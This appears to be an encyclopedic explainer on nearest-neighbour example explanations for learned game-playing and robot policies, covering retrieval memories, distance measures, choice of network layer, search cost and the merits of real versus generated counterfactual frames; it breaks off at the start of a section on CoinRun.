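# Nearest-neighbour example explanations for learned policies

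## What is a nearest-neighbour example explanation of a policy?

A nearest-neighbour example explanation accounts for a single decision of a trained agent by showing a similar real situation from a stored set, along with the action taken in it. For example, when an agent playing the arcade game Space Invaders moves left, a program searches millions of recorded frames for the one most similar to the current frame. It shows the two side by side, with a note that the agent also moved left in the recorded frame. The viewer has to work out what the two frames have in common, because the explanation doesn't state reasons or highlight pixels.

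The viewer wants to understand the agent's *policy*, the learned function that maps an observation to an action or to a probability for each available action. An *observation* is the input the policy receives at a given moment. For example, the Space Invaders agent in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) receives the current frame and the three before it, in monochrome, cropped and shrunk to 80 by 80 pixels. The *query observation* is the observation for which someone wants the policy's decision explained.

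Olson and colleagues split their agent's neural network into two parts. The first part, $A$, turns an observation $s$ into a vector of 256 numbers, $z = A(s)$. The second, $\pi$, turns $z$ into a probability for each action. The vector $z$ is a *latent representation*, which is a list of numbers that a network computes from an observation at a chosen layer. Because $\pi$ receives only $z$, anything in the frame that affects the action must be reflected in those 256 numbers. This is the main reason to compare situations by their latent representations rather than their pixels.

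There are two main ways to train a policy. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more of them. The Space Invaders agent was trained this way on 50 million frames, with the game score as its reward. In *behaviour cloning*, a policy learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, such as those of a person steering a robot arm. Nearest-neighbour explanation works for both, but the examples mean slightly different things in each case.

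### Like and unlike neighbours

The stored situations make up a *retrieval memory*, a list $(s_1, a_1), \dots, (s_N, a_N)$ of real observations, each paired with an action. Suppose the policy responds to the query $s$ with action $a$. If the search considers only entries that carry the same action, it returns the *nearest like neighbour*:

$$\arg\min_{i:\, a_i = a} \lVert A(s_i) - A(s) \rVert_2$$

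If it considers only entries with a different action, so that the condition becomes $a_i \neq a$, it returns the *nearest unlike neighbour*. (The choice of distance and the search of a large memory are technical subjects in their own right.)

A like neighbour shows where the agent has met something similar, so the viewer looks for what the frames share. The viewer looks for differences when the neighbour is unlike, because it shows a real situation that would have made the agent act differently. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) drew up twelve forms of explanation that people without technical training can follow, and tried them on 32 laypeople. They listed similar examples and counterfactual examples as separate forms.

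Olson and colleagues used a narrower version of the unlike neighbour. The viewer asks why the agent did not take a particular action, such as moving right, and the program returns the closest recorded frame in which the agent took that action. Their main proposal answered the same question with an artificial image. In one example, the agent moves left and shoots, but when a network redraws the frame without one of the enemies, the agent moves right. An image that changes the query just enough for the policy to choose another action is a *generated counterfactual*. A retrieved frame can serve the same purpose, but it also includes any other differences between that moment and the query.

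The condition on the action is easy to leave out. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of explanation by real examples, describes similar examples as the stored cases closest to the query. It lists as a major weakness of existing methods that many do not check whether the model treats the retrieved case the same way. A near-identical case with the opposite outcome will confuse someone who expects support for a decision, though the same case would be informative if it were labelled "unlike". Robot actions are often continuous quantities that almost never repeat exactly, so "the same action" has to mean the same within some tolerance, which whoever builds the explanation has to choose.

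The survey also describes a *semi-factual*, the stored case that is farthest from the query but still gets the same outcome ("even if the enemies were much lower, the agent would still move left"). It shows how far a case can differ from the query and still get the same decision, whereas a like neighbour is close to the query.

### Training data and play data

A retrieval memory can hold two kinds of recordings: *training data*, which the policy learned from, and *play data*, which was recorded while running the finished policy and was not used to train it.

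In behaviour cloning, the training data is the set of demonstrations, and the policy is trained to reproduce the action recorded for each frame. A retrieved demonstration may therefore have influenced the policy's decision, but similarity alone is not enough to establish whether it did, or by how much.

Training data is messier in reinforcement learning. The deep Q-network (DQN), an early and widely studied agent that plays Atari games, learns from a store of its own experience. Each entry holds an observation, the action taken, the reward and the next observation. Much of this experience dates from when the agent still played badly, so a frame from early in training may be labelled with an action that the finished policy would never take there. A viewer who assumes that label shows the policy's current behaviour will be wrong.

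Olson and colleagues used play data. After training, they let the agent play for another 25 million steps and stored the frame, latent representation and action at each one. Because these frames did not shape the policy, a viewer can use the memory to see what the agent does now in similar situations but not, strictly, where it met something similar during training. The agent's current behaviour may well be more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy it, which was the use Olson and colleagues had in mind. Play data is also available to people who never had access to the training run.

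Its labels are also imperfect. The recordings used ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent mostly follows its policy but takes a random action at a fixed rate, which was 0.2 in the recordings that trained the image generator. The memory for retrieval stored the action the agent took, so some of its frames must be labelled with a random action, and the images don't show which ones. *NICE* (2021), a method for classifiers, includes a check that would help. It accepts an unlike neighbour only if the model's own prediction for that case matches the recorded label. The equivalent for a policy is to run each stored observation through the network again and drop it if the policy's top choice differs from the stored action.

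### Realism, proximity and faithfulness

People praise examples for several different virtues, and arguments about this method often go wrong by sliding from one to another.

*Realism* is how much an image looks like one the environment produces. Olson and colleagues call it fidelity, and they measured it by asking people to rate game images from 1 ("completely fake") to 6 ("completely real"). A retrieved frame is automatically realistic because the game produced it. Poché and colleagues make the same point about all real examples, but call the property plausibility.

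*Proximity* is how little the example differs from the query observation. Retrieval does not guarantee proximity, because the nearest entry in a memory can still be far from the query. Olson and colleagues report that even with 25 million frames, the search sometimes returned a frame that was not close to the query.

Which states count as near also depends on what the distance measures. In *Graying the black box*, an early study of what DQNs learn, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) give an example from the submarine game Seaquest. A few pixels on the screen show whether the player has picked up a diver. Surfacing with a diver refills the air supply, but surfacing without one costs a life. Two frames can therefore look almost identical even though the right action in one is fatal in the other. Zahavy and colleagues write that similar-looking states often call for different actions in reinforcement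 learning, whereas neighbouring inputs in other machine-learning problems usually share a label.

*Faithfulness* is how far an explanation reflects what made the policy choose its action. An example can be real and very close to the query without being faithful. In a case that Poché and colleagues describe, both images contain something red and round, and the viewer may credit the colour when the model responded to the shape. Olson and colleagues use the word in a different sense when they write that retrieved frames are always "faithful to the game". They mean that the frames are realistic, not that they reflect the policy's reasons.

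There are policies for which the neighbours really are the reason. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation* (2021) presents a robot policy that has no separate network for choosing actions. It encodes the camera image as a vector $e$, finds the $k$ demonstration frames with the closest vectors $e^{(i)}$, and outputs a weighted average of the actions $a^{(i)}$ recorded with them:

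$$\hat{a} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \exp\!\left(-\lVert e - e^{(i)} \rVert_2\right) a^{(i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp\!\left(-\lVert e - e^{(j)} \rVert_2\right)}$$

Closer frames get more weight. Showing someone those $k$ frames and their weights shows them the actual computation. A more recent imitation-learning method, *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026), also starts from the nearest training demonstrations, but replaces the weighted average with a learned selector that picks a single best neighbour. The selected demonstration matters most in that design, but it may not be the closest.

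Even with these policies, viewers cannot tell from the frames why the encoder placed them near the query. An ordinary policy network is a harder case because it computes its action without consulting any memory, and a separate program looks up the neighbour afterwards. The robot policy works only if similar observations call for similar actions, an assumption its designers state. Anyone who reads a retrieved frame as the reason for a network's decision also assumes that the network treats the two cases alike because of the features the viewer notices.

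### Origins

Nearest-neighbour search is much older than the learned policies it is now used to explain. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed nearest-neighbour classification in 1951. *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967) analysed its simplest form, which gives an unclassified point the class of the nearest point whose class is already known. The rule needs no knowledge of the probabilities behind the data, but its error rate cannot be lower than the Bayes error, the lowest that any rule could achieve with full knowledge of those probabilities. Anyone can explain this kind of classifier's decision by looking up the neighbour that determined it.

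The nearest unlike neighbour was used for other purposes before it was used to explain decisions to people. Dasarathy (1995), in *Nearest unlike neighbor (NUN)*, took the concept from earlier work on designing nearest-neighbour systems and derived a measure of confidence from it. Comparing this measure with a threshold set by the user indicates whether to accept the system's decision.

Nearest-neighbour example explanations come from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution. The standard cycle has four steps (retrieve, reuse, revise, retain), and a system that follows it can justify an answer by showing the old case it used. Researchers later used the retrieval step to explain models that do not reason from cases. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020) calls this combination a twin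 system, in which an opaque model makes the prediction and a case-based system finds the example. When a loan is refused, for instance, the paper suggests that the most useful case for the applicant may be a nearest unlike neighbour, such as a similar application for a slightly smaller sum that was approved.

The example can provide information about the opaque model only if the similarity measure uses that model, because searching over raw inputs mostly gives information about the data. According to Poché and colleagues, Caruana and colleagues proposed measuring similarity by the distance between activations in a network's last hidden layer.

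Research on game-playing agents developed similar components by a different route. The 2015 paper that introduced the DQN included a map of the network's latent representations for Space Invaders. The map covered game states from half an hour of human play and two hours of the agent's play. The network's vectors for these states were reduced to two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points together. Screenshots beside some of the points showed readers which situations had ended up close together. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes such plots as familiar in the field by then, but notes that each map rests on one agent's representation, so it offers no obvious way to compare two agents.

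Zahavy and colleagues made the map interactive. They ran trained DQNs, recorded 120,000 game states with the 512 activations of the last hidden layer for each, and plotted every state as a point. Clicking on a point shows the game frame and a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the network's value estimate. The user can then step forwards or backwards through that stretch of play. Someone who finds the current situation on the map and clicks on the points around it is doing nearest-neighbour explanation by hand. But Zahavy and colleagues used individual frames to help describe the policy as a whole, by finding clusters of states and the routes between them.

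The remaining step was to automate the lookup for a single decision, using distances between the full vectors instead of positions on a flattened map. Olson and colleagues did this for the nearest unlike neighbour in 2021. When Poché and colleagues surveyed the field two years later, they knew of only one method that used nearest unlike neighbours as explanations, an older case-based system called KLEOR. They were surprised that so few people had tried real counterfactuals. Their survey covers examples from training data, which may be why they did not count Olson and colleagues' Space Invaders work, which used a memory of play data. That work was also easy to overlook because Olson and colleagues had built it as a "naive baseline" to compare with their generated images.

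## How is the nearest real observation found?

A program turns the query and every stored observation into vectors in the same way, then picks the observation whose vector is closest to the query's. The program's designer chooses which vectors to use, how to measure distance and which observations to leave out. Different choices can produce quite different observations for the same decision.

### The procedure

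Before anyone asks for an explanation, the program collects observations and actions, either from the training data or by running the finished policy. It passes each observation $s_i$ through an encoder, which may be the policy's own network up to some layer, and saves the resulting vector $z_i$ with the frame and the action $a_i$. Saving where the frame came from is also useful. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) store a trajectory number and a frame index with each vector so that their robot can continue along the demonstration it has matched. An explanation program could use the same two numbers to play the seconds before and after the retrieved frame.

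When a query arrives, the program encodes it as $z$ and measures the distance from $z$ to the stored vectors. Two distances are common. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points:

$$d_E(z, z') = \sqrt{\sum_j (z_j - z'_j)^2}$$

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$d_C(z, z') = 1 - \frac{z \cdot z'}{\lVert z \rVert_2 \, \lVert z' \rVert_2}$$

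If the program first scales every vector to length one, both distances give the same ranking, because then $d_E^2 = 2 d_C$.

Let $E$ be the set of entries that the program is allowed to return, and let $d$ be the chosen distance. If the policy takes action $a$ on the query, the earlier definitions of the nearest like neighbour $i^+$ and the nearest unlike neighbour $i^-$ become

$$i^+ = \arg\min_{i \in E,\; a_i = a} d(z_i, z), \qquad i^- = \arg\min_{i \in E,\; a_i \neq a} d(z_i, z)$$

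For a robot with continuous actions, the condition $a_i = a$ becomes $\lVert a_i - a \rVert_2 \le \delta$, where $\delta$ is the tolerance.

The set $E$ matters because consecutive frames of a recording are almost identical. If the query comes from a recorded episode, its nearest neighbour is usually the frame just before or after it, and the viewer learns nothing from seeing it. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) therefore excluded all frames from the query's own episode when they looked up the five nearest neighbours of each frame. Several neighbours may also come from one other episode. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) avoid this by allowing at most one neighbour per demonstration. Their memory holds every second frame of 1,693 demonstrations of simulated robot-arm tasks, about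 137,000 entries.

Leaving out the query's own episode can remove the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the closest real observation with a different action. That observation may be the frame just before the policy switched to the query's action. A narrower rule, such as leaving out only the frames on either side of the query that share its action, would keep it.

The search always returns something, even if nothing in the memory resembles the query. He et al. therefore set a minimum similarity. When the best match falls below it, their robot treats the scene as unfamiliar and switches to a safe fallback. An explanation program could say "no close example" instead. The threshold takes some tuning. In a test on seven altered scenes, with changes such as added objects, different lighting or a photograph of a cat in place of one camera view, one version of their encoder flagged all seven as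 unfamiliar at a threshold of 0.9, but only two at 0.75.

Finally, the program displays the two frames with their actions. A viewer may miss small differences, so Olson and colleagues added a highlight to their generated images. They subtract one image from the other, take the absolute value at each pixel, blur the result and lay it over the original frame in a single bright colour. The same method works on a retrieved frame, but it marks every difference between two separate moments of play, and most of those differences may have nothing to do with the action.

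### A worked example

Suppose an encoder turns each frame into two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the policy moves left whenever $z_1$ is larger than $z_2$. The query is $(1.0, 0.5)$, so the policy moves left. The memory holds four entries.

| Stored vector | Action | Euclidean distance to query | Cosine distance to query |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.4) | LEFT | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| (0.8, 0.9) | RIGHT | 0.45 | 0.072 |
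| (1.0, 1.8) | RIGHT | 1.30 | 0.175 |
| (3.0, 0.5) | LEFT | 2.00 | 0.044 |

The first Euclidean distance, for instance, is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.14$. The closest LEFT entry, $(1.1, 0.4)$, becomes the like neighbour. The closer of the two RIGHT entries, $(0.8, 0.9)$, becomes the unlike neighbour.

Cosine distance picks the same two neighbours but ranks the rest differently. The entry $(3.0, 0.5)$ moves from last place to second because it points in roughly the same direction as the query, though it is further from the origin. The cosine ranking arguably suits the policy better in this example, since multiplying both numbers by the same positive amount never changes which is larger. A real network may not behave this way.

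The example also shows that an entry can be close to the query in the policy's representation without being equivalent to it for the decision. A fifth entry at $(3.0, 2.5)$ would be the farthest from the query, at a Euclidean distance of 2.83, yet $z_1$ exceeds $z_2$ by 0.5 in both. The entry at $(0.8, 0.9)$ is far closer but gets the opposite action. Euclidean distance includes every difference between the vectors, even those that don't affect the network's output. Some methods, such as the one in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021), therefore weight each number by its contribution to the prediction.

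### Pixels, an outside encoder or the policy's own layer

The simplest search compares pixels. It needs no network, but large areas of background affect the result more than a small object that determines the action. Grachev and colleagues tested a crude version on a robot arm controlled by retrieved demonstrations. When they replaced the encoder's vectors with images of 16 by 16 pixels, the success rate fell from 99.8% to zero on ten tasks that share a scene containing several small objects.

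An outside encoder is a network trained for another purpose. For example, Grachev and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image network, with the weights learned from labelling photographs. Other researchers train an encoder on the robot's own images. According to *RE4* (2026), VINN, the robot policy that averages its neighbours' actions, uses an encoder trained on demonstration frames without action labels. Comparing images with these encoders is better for recognising objects and layouts than comparing pixels.

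Neither approach can show how a particular policy represents the scene. Suppose one Space Invaders policy tracks enemy bullets and another ignores them. An outside encoder assigns the same vectors whichever policy is playing, so the distances are also the same. If both policies move left, and the memory and its action labels are the same, the program returns the same neighbours for both, and the viewer cannot use them to tell the policies apart.

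The policy's own layer is different because the distances depend on what that network computes. If the network's vector does not change when the bullets move, the search cannot distinguish frames that differ only in bullet position, and the retrieved frames may have bullets anywhere. A viewer who notices this learns something about the policy. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that Caruana and colleagues proposed comparing hidden-layer activations in 1999, using a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and retrieving past patients as examples.

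Freed and colleagues compared two agents that learned to lift a cube with a robot arm. Behind the arm was a picture of a real room, drawn at random from 88 rooms. DreamerV3 learns partly by reconstructing the camera image, while VIBES learns to predict rewards and its own next latent representation. The two were about equally good at the task, but on average 40.9% of DreamerV3's nearest neighbours had the same room in the background as the query, compared with 8.0% for VIBES. The figure would be about 1.1% for an encoder that ignored the background completely.

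The neighbours show what information DreamerV3's representation contains. The policy can use only that information, but it may not use all of it. The representation has to include the background because DreamerV3 has to reconstruct it, and the part of the network that picks the action may ignore the background. The neighbours are therefore not enough to conclude that DreamerV3 chooses its actions based on the room.

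Neighbours from a policy's own layer can also look wrong to a person. In another test by Freed and colleagues, a simple arm had to reach a target. Some neighbours showed the arm and the target rotated together around the centre of the image. Such a rotation doesn't change the best sequence of movements, and the encoder seems to have learned this. A viewer who expects the images to look alike would probably dismiss the match as an error, but it shows something about the agent that a pixel search would miss.

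### Early and late layers

A network has many layers, and each one gives a different set of neighbours. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, so their neighbours tend to look like the query. Later layers are closer to the decision.

Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, compared layers of image classifiers. For each of 1,000 test images, they found the nearest training image at several layers, using cosine distance, and checked whether its label matched the network's prediction. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the labels matched 33% of the time at the first layer, 76% in the middle of the network and 88% at the last layer. For handwritten digits, the match rate rose from 96% at the first layer to 99.8%. They concluded that the last layer is the best place to search.

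That conclusion only partly applies to policies. If the program filters by action, the like neighbour's action will match whichever layer is used, and the choice of layer determines which of the matching frames the viewer sees. The layer can also be too late in the network. If the program compared the final action probabilities, every frame in which the policy was nearly certain to move left would be almost equally close, and the nearest one might look nothing like the query. The last hidden layer is a sensible default because it still describes the scene in some detail and everything that affects the action passes through it.

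A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. It takes images and a written instruction and outputs actions. Its layers contain separate vectors for different parts of the image and for the words. Grachev and colleagues chose a layer for each VLA by testing how well the neighbours' actions predicted the recorded action in held-out demonstrations. They then searched for neighbours using only the image vectors.

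In one group of ten tasks, the scene is always the same and only the instruction differs. Some VLAs process the image before the instruction, so their image vectors cannot reflect what the robot has been told to do. When the search compared these vectors, 76% to 82% of the nearest neighbours came from the same task as the query, similar to the 79% for ResNet-18, which never receives the instruction. In models whose image vectors can take the instruction into account, 96% to 100% did. A search that uses the policy's own layer can therefore still miss information the policy relies on if it uses the wrong part of that layer.

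Training can also make a layer less useful for retrieval. When π0, a VLA, was adapted to these tasks, its image vectors collapsed into one cluster per task. The search still found the right task but became worse at finding the right moment. The typical gap between a frame and its nearest neighbour in another demonstration grew from 2.8% to 5.2% of the episode.

### One frame or a short history

A single frame does not show which way things are moving. A bullet halfway up the screen may be rising from the player's ship or falling from an enemy. Olson and colleagues' agent receives four frames at once, so its latent representation can reflect movement. Their program displays only one frame, but people could click on the query image to play the current and three previous steps. A retrieved example needs to be playable too, or the viewer may not notice that objects in two similar frames were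 moving in opposite directions.

If the encoder takes only one frame, the program can add the history to the distance instead. Grachev and colleagues compare the query with entry $i$, then compare what the robot saw $\Delta$ steps earlier with what came $\Delta$ steps before entry $i$ in its demonstration:

$$d_{\text{total}} = d_{\text{now}} + w \, d_{\text{before}}$$

Here $d_{\text{now}}$ compares the two current moments, $d_{\text{before}}$ compares the two earlier ones, leaving out the instruction, and $w$ sets how much the history counts. The added term is meant to separate moments that look alike but belong to different stages of a task. In their tests it made almost no difference to the robot's success, perhaps because few moments in those tasks are ambiguous. It may well help more in games with fast-moving objects.

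### One neighbour or several

Robot policies that act on retrieved examples usually do better with several neighbours, because averaging smooths out the quirks of individual demonstrations. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (2026), VINN predicted held-out actions better with ten neighbours than with one, five or twenty. Grachev and colleagues found that success hardly changed between 4 and 32 neighbours but dropped by 13 percentage points with only one.

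These results do not settle how many examples to show a person, because people can't average ten pictures. A single neighbour is quick to take in, but the viewer can't tell which of its many similarities to the query matter. Three or four neighbours help, because any feature that varies among them is less likely to be the reason they matched. Even if the program shows only one frame, it can look up more and report how many led to the same action. If nine of the ten nearest situations also led to LEFT, the viewer learns that the displayed frame is typical. A count of five suggests that the query lies close to a boundary between actions.

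### Combining images, robot state and language

A robot's observation may include camera images, the position of its arm and an instruction, all on different scales. If the program joins the numbers without rescaling them, the part with the largest values dominates the distance.

In the four-entry example, changing the unit of $z_2$ can change the unlike neighbour. If $z_2$ is recorded in a unit ten times larger, its values shrink by a factor of ten. The query becomes $(1.0, 0.05)$ and the two RIGHT entries become $(0.8, 0.09)$ and $(1.0, 0.18)$. Their distances from the query are now 0.20 and 0.13, so the unlike neighbour switches from the first to the second, even though the situations and the policy's choices are the same.

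Grachev and colleagues avoid this by computing a separate distance $d_r$ for each kind of input $r$ and dividing it by a typical value $s_r$:

$$d(q, i) = \sum_r \frac{w_r}{s_r} \, d_r(q, i)$$

The scale $s_r$ is the median distance between pairs of frames from the same task for images and robot state, and between different instructions for language. After scaling by $s_r$, a distance of 1 is typical for each kind of input, and the weights $w_r$ set how much each kind counts.

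Another approach is to shrink the largest part, the image features. *Geometry-aware Policy Imitation* (2025) reuses the image encoder of an existing robot policy, which gives 512 numbers per image. It combines the features from two time steps, compresses them to 16 numbers, and joins these to the robot's last two positions, rescaled to balance the image features. *CLASS* (2025) more simply joins the robot state and image features and scales the whole vector to length one. This puts different observations on the same scale but does not balance the robot state against the image features within each observation.

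The weights are a weak point for explanation. Grachev and colleagues tuned their search to make the robot succeed, which suits a controller. But such a search returns examples that are useful for the task, and the policy under study may weigh its inputs quite differently. If someone sets the weights by hand, the neighbours partly reflect that person's opinion of what matters.

### The cost of searching a large memory

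The plain method compares the query with every entry, so the work grows in proportion to $N \times d$ for $N$ entries of $d$ numbers each. Olson and colleagues' memory of 25 million frames, with 256 numbers per frame, holds 6.4 billion numbers, or about 26 gigabytes at four bytes each. The agent's raw input has $80 \times 80 \times 4 = 25{,}600$ numbers per observation, so a pixel search would have to process a hundred times as many. The gap was smaller in measurements by He and colleagues, who used a much smaller memory. Their pixel search took about 0.09 seconds per query, and their search over short vectors about 0.009 seconds.

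The simplest way to make the search smaller is to store fewer observations. Neighbouring frames add little, so it is enough to keep every second or every tenth frame. Removing whole episodes is riskier. When Grachev and colleagues kept half of their demonstrations, the robot's success rate fell by 3 percentage points, and when they kept a tenth, it fell by 14. With fewer stored observations, the nearest example available for an explanation is also likely to be further away.

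*Approximate search* examines only part of the memory, with a small risk of missing the closest entry. *Planning with RL and episodic-memory behavioral priors* (2022) divides the latent space into a grid and first searches the cells around the query. If nothing there is good enough, it searches the whole grid, which takes longer and always returns a match, though it may be a poor one. A popular alternative, cited in *Tactile Memory with Soft Robot* (2026), is the hierarchical navigable small world graph (HNSW), which links each stored vector to some of its near neighbours. The search starts at one vector, moves to a linked vector that is closer to the query, and repeats until no linked vector is closer. Extra layers with fewer vectors and longer links let the search cross the space in a few steps, so it compares the query with only a tiny fraction of the memory.

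Missing the closest like neighbour rarely matters, since the second closest is usually just as good. If the program looks for an unlike neighbour by fetching the 100 nearest entries and then filtering by action, it may find none, because all 100 may share the query's action. Building a separate index for each action solves this when there are only a few actions.

Many explanation programs do not need approximate search, because a person studying a decision can wait longer than a robot that must choose its next movement within a fraction of a second. An ordinary computer can easily run an exact search over a few million short vectors, which rules out approximation error as the reason an example looks strange.

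## What is gained by showing real observations instead of generated ones?

Generated counterfactuals can be closer to the query than recorded frames. But the game might never produce the generated image, and even if it did, the agent might not take the alternative action.

### What a recording guarantees

The most basic advantage of a recorded frame is that it shows a possible situation. Atari images follow the rules of the game, which simple edits easily break. Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, gave this as their reason for not using two existing computer vision methods. One swaps regions between two images, and the other fills in regions with new content. Either could leave half an enemy or a second ship on the screen.

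A recorded frame also has no generator artefacts, such as blurred or missing objects. Such artefacts can mislead viewers, who use a counterfactual by treating every difference between the two images as a possible reason for the agent's action. If the generator fails to draw a bullet, the viewer may reasonably conclude that the agent was reacting to the bullet.

A viewer can also play a recording to see how the situation arose and what the agent did next. A generated frame is a single image with no history, which is a problem for agents that detect movement by comparing several frames. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) checks how such an agent responds to a generated frame by giving it four copies of that frame, so nothing appears to move. A recorded observation includes the four frames the agent received.

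Retrieval does not need a second model to produce the image. A generator is another neural network, and its settings affect the explanation. In the method of Olson and colleagues, a training weight, $\lambda$, controls how much the generated frame changes. Low values produce almost invisible changes, and high values produce distorted frames. Olson and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 50 for most agents but to 100 for an agent with a deliberate flaw, to make the changes easier to see. The amount of change a viewer sees therefore depends on both $\lambda$ and the agent. Retrieval also involves choices, such as the encoder and the distance, but they only affect which real frame appears, not its contents. Poché and colleagues add that people accept real examples more readily because no model is being used to explain another.

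Finally, retrieval avoids *adversarial images*, which are inputs with changes too small for people to notice that nevertheless alter a network's output. A search for the smallest change that makes the agent move right can easily produce such an image, and a person would learn nothing from it. Olson and colleagues therefore warn against judging a generated frame by how likely the agent is to take the target action in it. Nobody has optimised a recorded frame to fool the policy, unless someone has tampered with the recordings. The viewer may still miss the important difference between a recorded frame and the query, such as the few pixels in Seaquest that show whether a diver is on board.

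### How a generator makes a counterfactual frame

Olson and colleagues train a generator $G$ to redraw a frame $s$ from a summary of 16 numbers, $E(s)$, and the agent's action probabilities. Another network learns to predict those probabilities from the summary, while the encoder $E$ learns to make the prediction fail. This pushes information about the action out of the summary, so the generator has to rely on the probabilities and draws a different frame when they change. The program then needs suitable probabilities for the target action $a'$. Simply setting $a'$ to 100% can give unrealistic frames, because the agent may never produce such an output. Instead, an encoder $E_w$ compresses the agent's latent representation $A(s)$ into a better-behaved space, and the program starts from the query's position there and looks for a point $z_w$ that minimises

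$$\lVert z_w - E_w(A(s)) \rVert_2^2 + \log\bigl(1 - \pi(D_w(z_w), a')\bigr)$$

The first term keeps the point close to the query, and the second falls as $a'$ becomes more likely. The decoder $D_w$ turns the point back into a latent representation. The agent's final layers, $\pi$, use this representation to compute new action probabilities. The generator combines these probabilities with the original summary to draw the counterfactual frame.

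Generated observations are sometimes impossible. In one Seaquest example, the generator drew the player's submarine in two places at once, although no training frame contained two submarines. The generator can also leave out small objects, because they cover so few pixels that omitting them has little effect on its training error. Olson and colleagues reduced this problem by ignoring errors of up to two brightness levels out of 255, so that tiny errors across the background no longer outweighed a missing bullet. Shots in Space Invaders still occasionally disappeared, and Olson and colleagues point out that this could matter more in a game like Pong, where the ball is only a few pixels wide.

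Most of the artefacts were minor, such as slight blurring, and Olson and colleagues think longer training, more data and better architectures would probably fix some of them. Better image quality would weaken the case for real frames but not remove it, because even a perfectly sharp generated frame shows a situation in which nobody has recorded or seen the agent act.

### Can people tell the difference?

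Olson and colleagues tested the realism of their generated frames on 30 people who were not experts in machine learning. Each person played Space Invaders for five minutes, then rated 30 images in random order on a six-point scale from "completely fake" to "completely real". Ten images came from the game, ten from the full generator, and ten from an ablated version without most of its components, which produced frames directly from the agent's latent representation.

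The average ratings were 1.93 for the ablated version, 4.00 for the full generator and 4.97 for real frames. On this scale, 4 means "more than half real" and 5 means "most parts real". The low score for the ablated version shows that people could recognise poor images. They were not certain that the real frames were real, so a perfect generator should score about 5, not 6.

The difference between the full generator and the real frames was not statistically significant (p = 0.458, one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test), but this does not show that they looked equally real. A high p-value means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one, especially in a small study. To show that two kinds of image are equally realistic, researchers need an equivalence test, in which they choose the largest gap they would consider negligible, such as half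 a point, and test whether the true gap is smaller. The observed gap was 0.97 points, almost a full step on the scale, and the results don't include a spread or confidence interval.

The p-value is also surprisingly high for such a gap. The test ranks the paired differences by size and compares the positive ranks with the negative ones, so a value near 0.5 means the two sides were almost balanced. This could happen if a minority of people rated the real frames much higher and the rest slightly preferred the generated ones, but we can't check this from the averages alone. Olson and colleagues concluded that their generated frames looked close to real but not perfect, which is a fair reading of the averages.

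### Evidence from image classifiers

Research on image classifiers provides stronger evidence for showing real images, although it concerns a different kind of explanation. A *feature visualisation* is a synthetic image that shows what one part of a network responds to. A program usually starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until that part responds as strongly as possible. The simple alternative is to show real photographs that produce a strong response.

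Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared real and synthetic images in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They studied feature maps in Inception V1, a network trained to label photographs. A feature map is a set of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. In each trial, people saw reference images for one feature map, either all synthetic or all real. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate the feature map strongly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

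The ten participants in the main experiment were 92% accurate with real reference images and 82% accurate with synthetic ones. With real images, they were also more confident when they answered correctly, and about 3.7 seconds faster. The synthetic images did still help, since accuracy was close to chance without any reference images.

A second experiment with 23 participants gave the same overall result. Experts and laypeople performed about equally well, and both groups did better with real images. When people saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 73% for real images and 65% for synthetic ones. Much of the benefit of real images came from seeing several, which is relevant to programs that display a single neighbour.

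The design may have favoured real images, because people were choosing between two real photographs, and a real reference image looks more like a photograph than a synthetic one does, regardless of what it reveals about the network. But people usually want to know how a network treats real inputs, which is why Borowski and colleagues tested it this way. The bigger limitation for policies is that feature visualisations are not counterfactuals. They exaggerate a pattern and are not designed to look realistic or resemble a particular query, so we can't tell from the study how retrieved frames would compare with Olson and colleagues' much more realistic counterfactuals.

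Later studies found the same advantage. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, repeated the experiment online, showing each participant only real or only synthetic reference images. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) reports that real images were easier to interpret in both studies. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) adds a study from 2023 and reports that feature visualisations are consistently less interpretable. The replications are not fully independent, since Zimmermann worked on all three studies.

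*Don't trust your eyes* also suggests a possible reason. Through most of Inception V1, synthetic images made for the last layer take very different paths from real photographs. Someone who studies such an image may be learning about a response that rarely occurs in normal use. The same could happen with a generated game frame that looks convincing to a person but is unusual for the policy, though the analysis did not cover policies.

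### Why researchers used real frames for a game-playing agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) tried feature visualisation on an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. For every layer after the first, the method produced only featureless clouds of colour.

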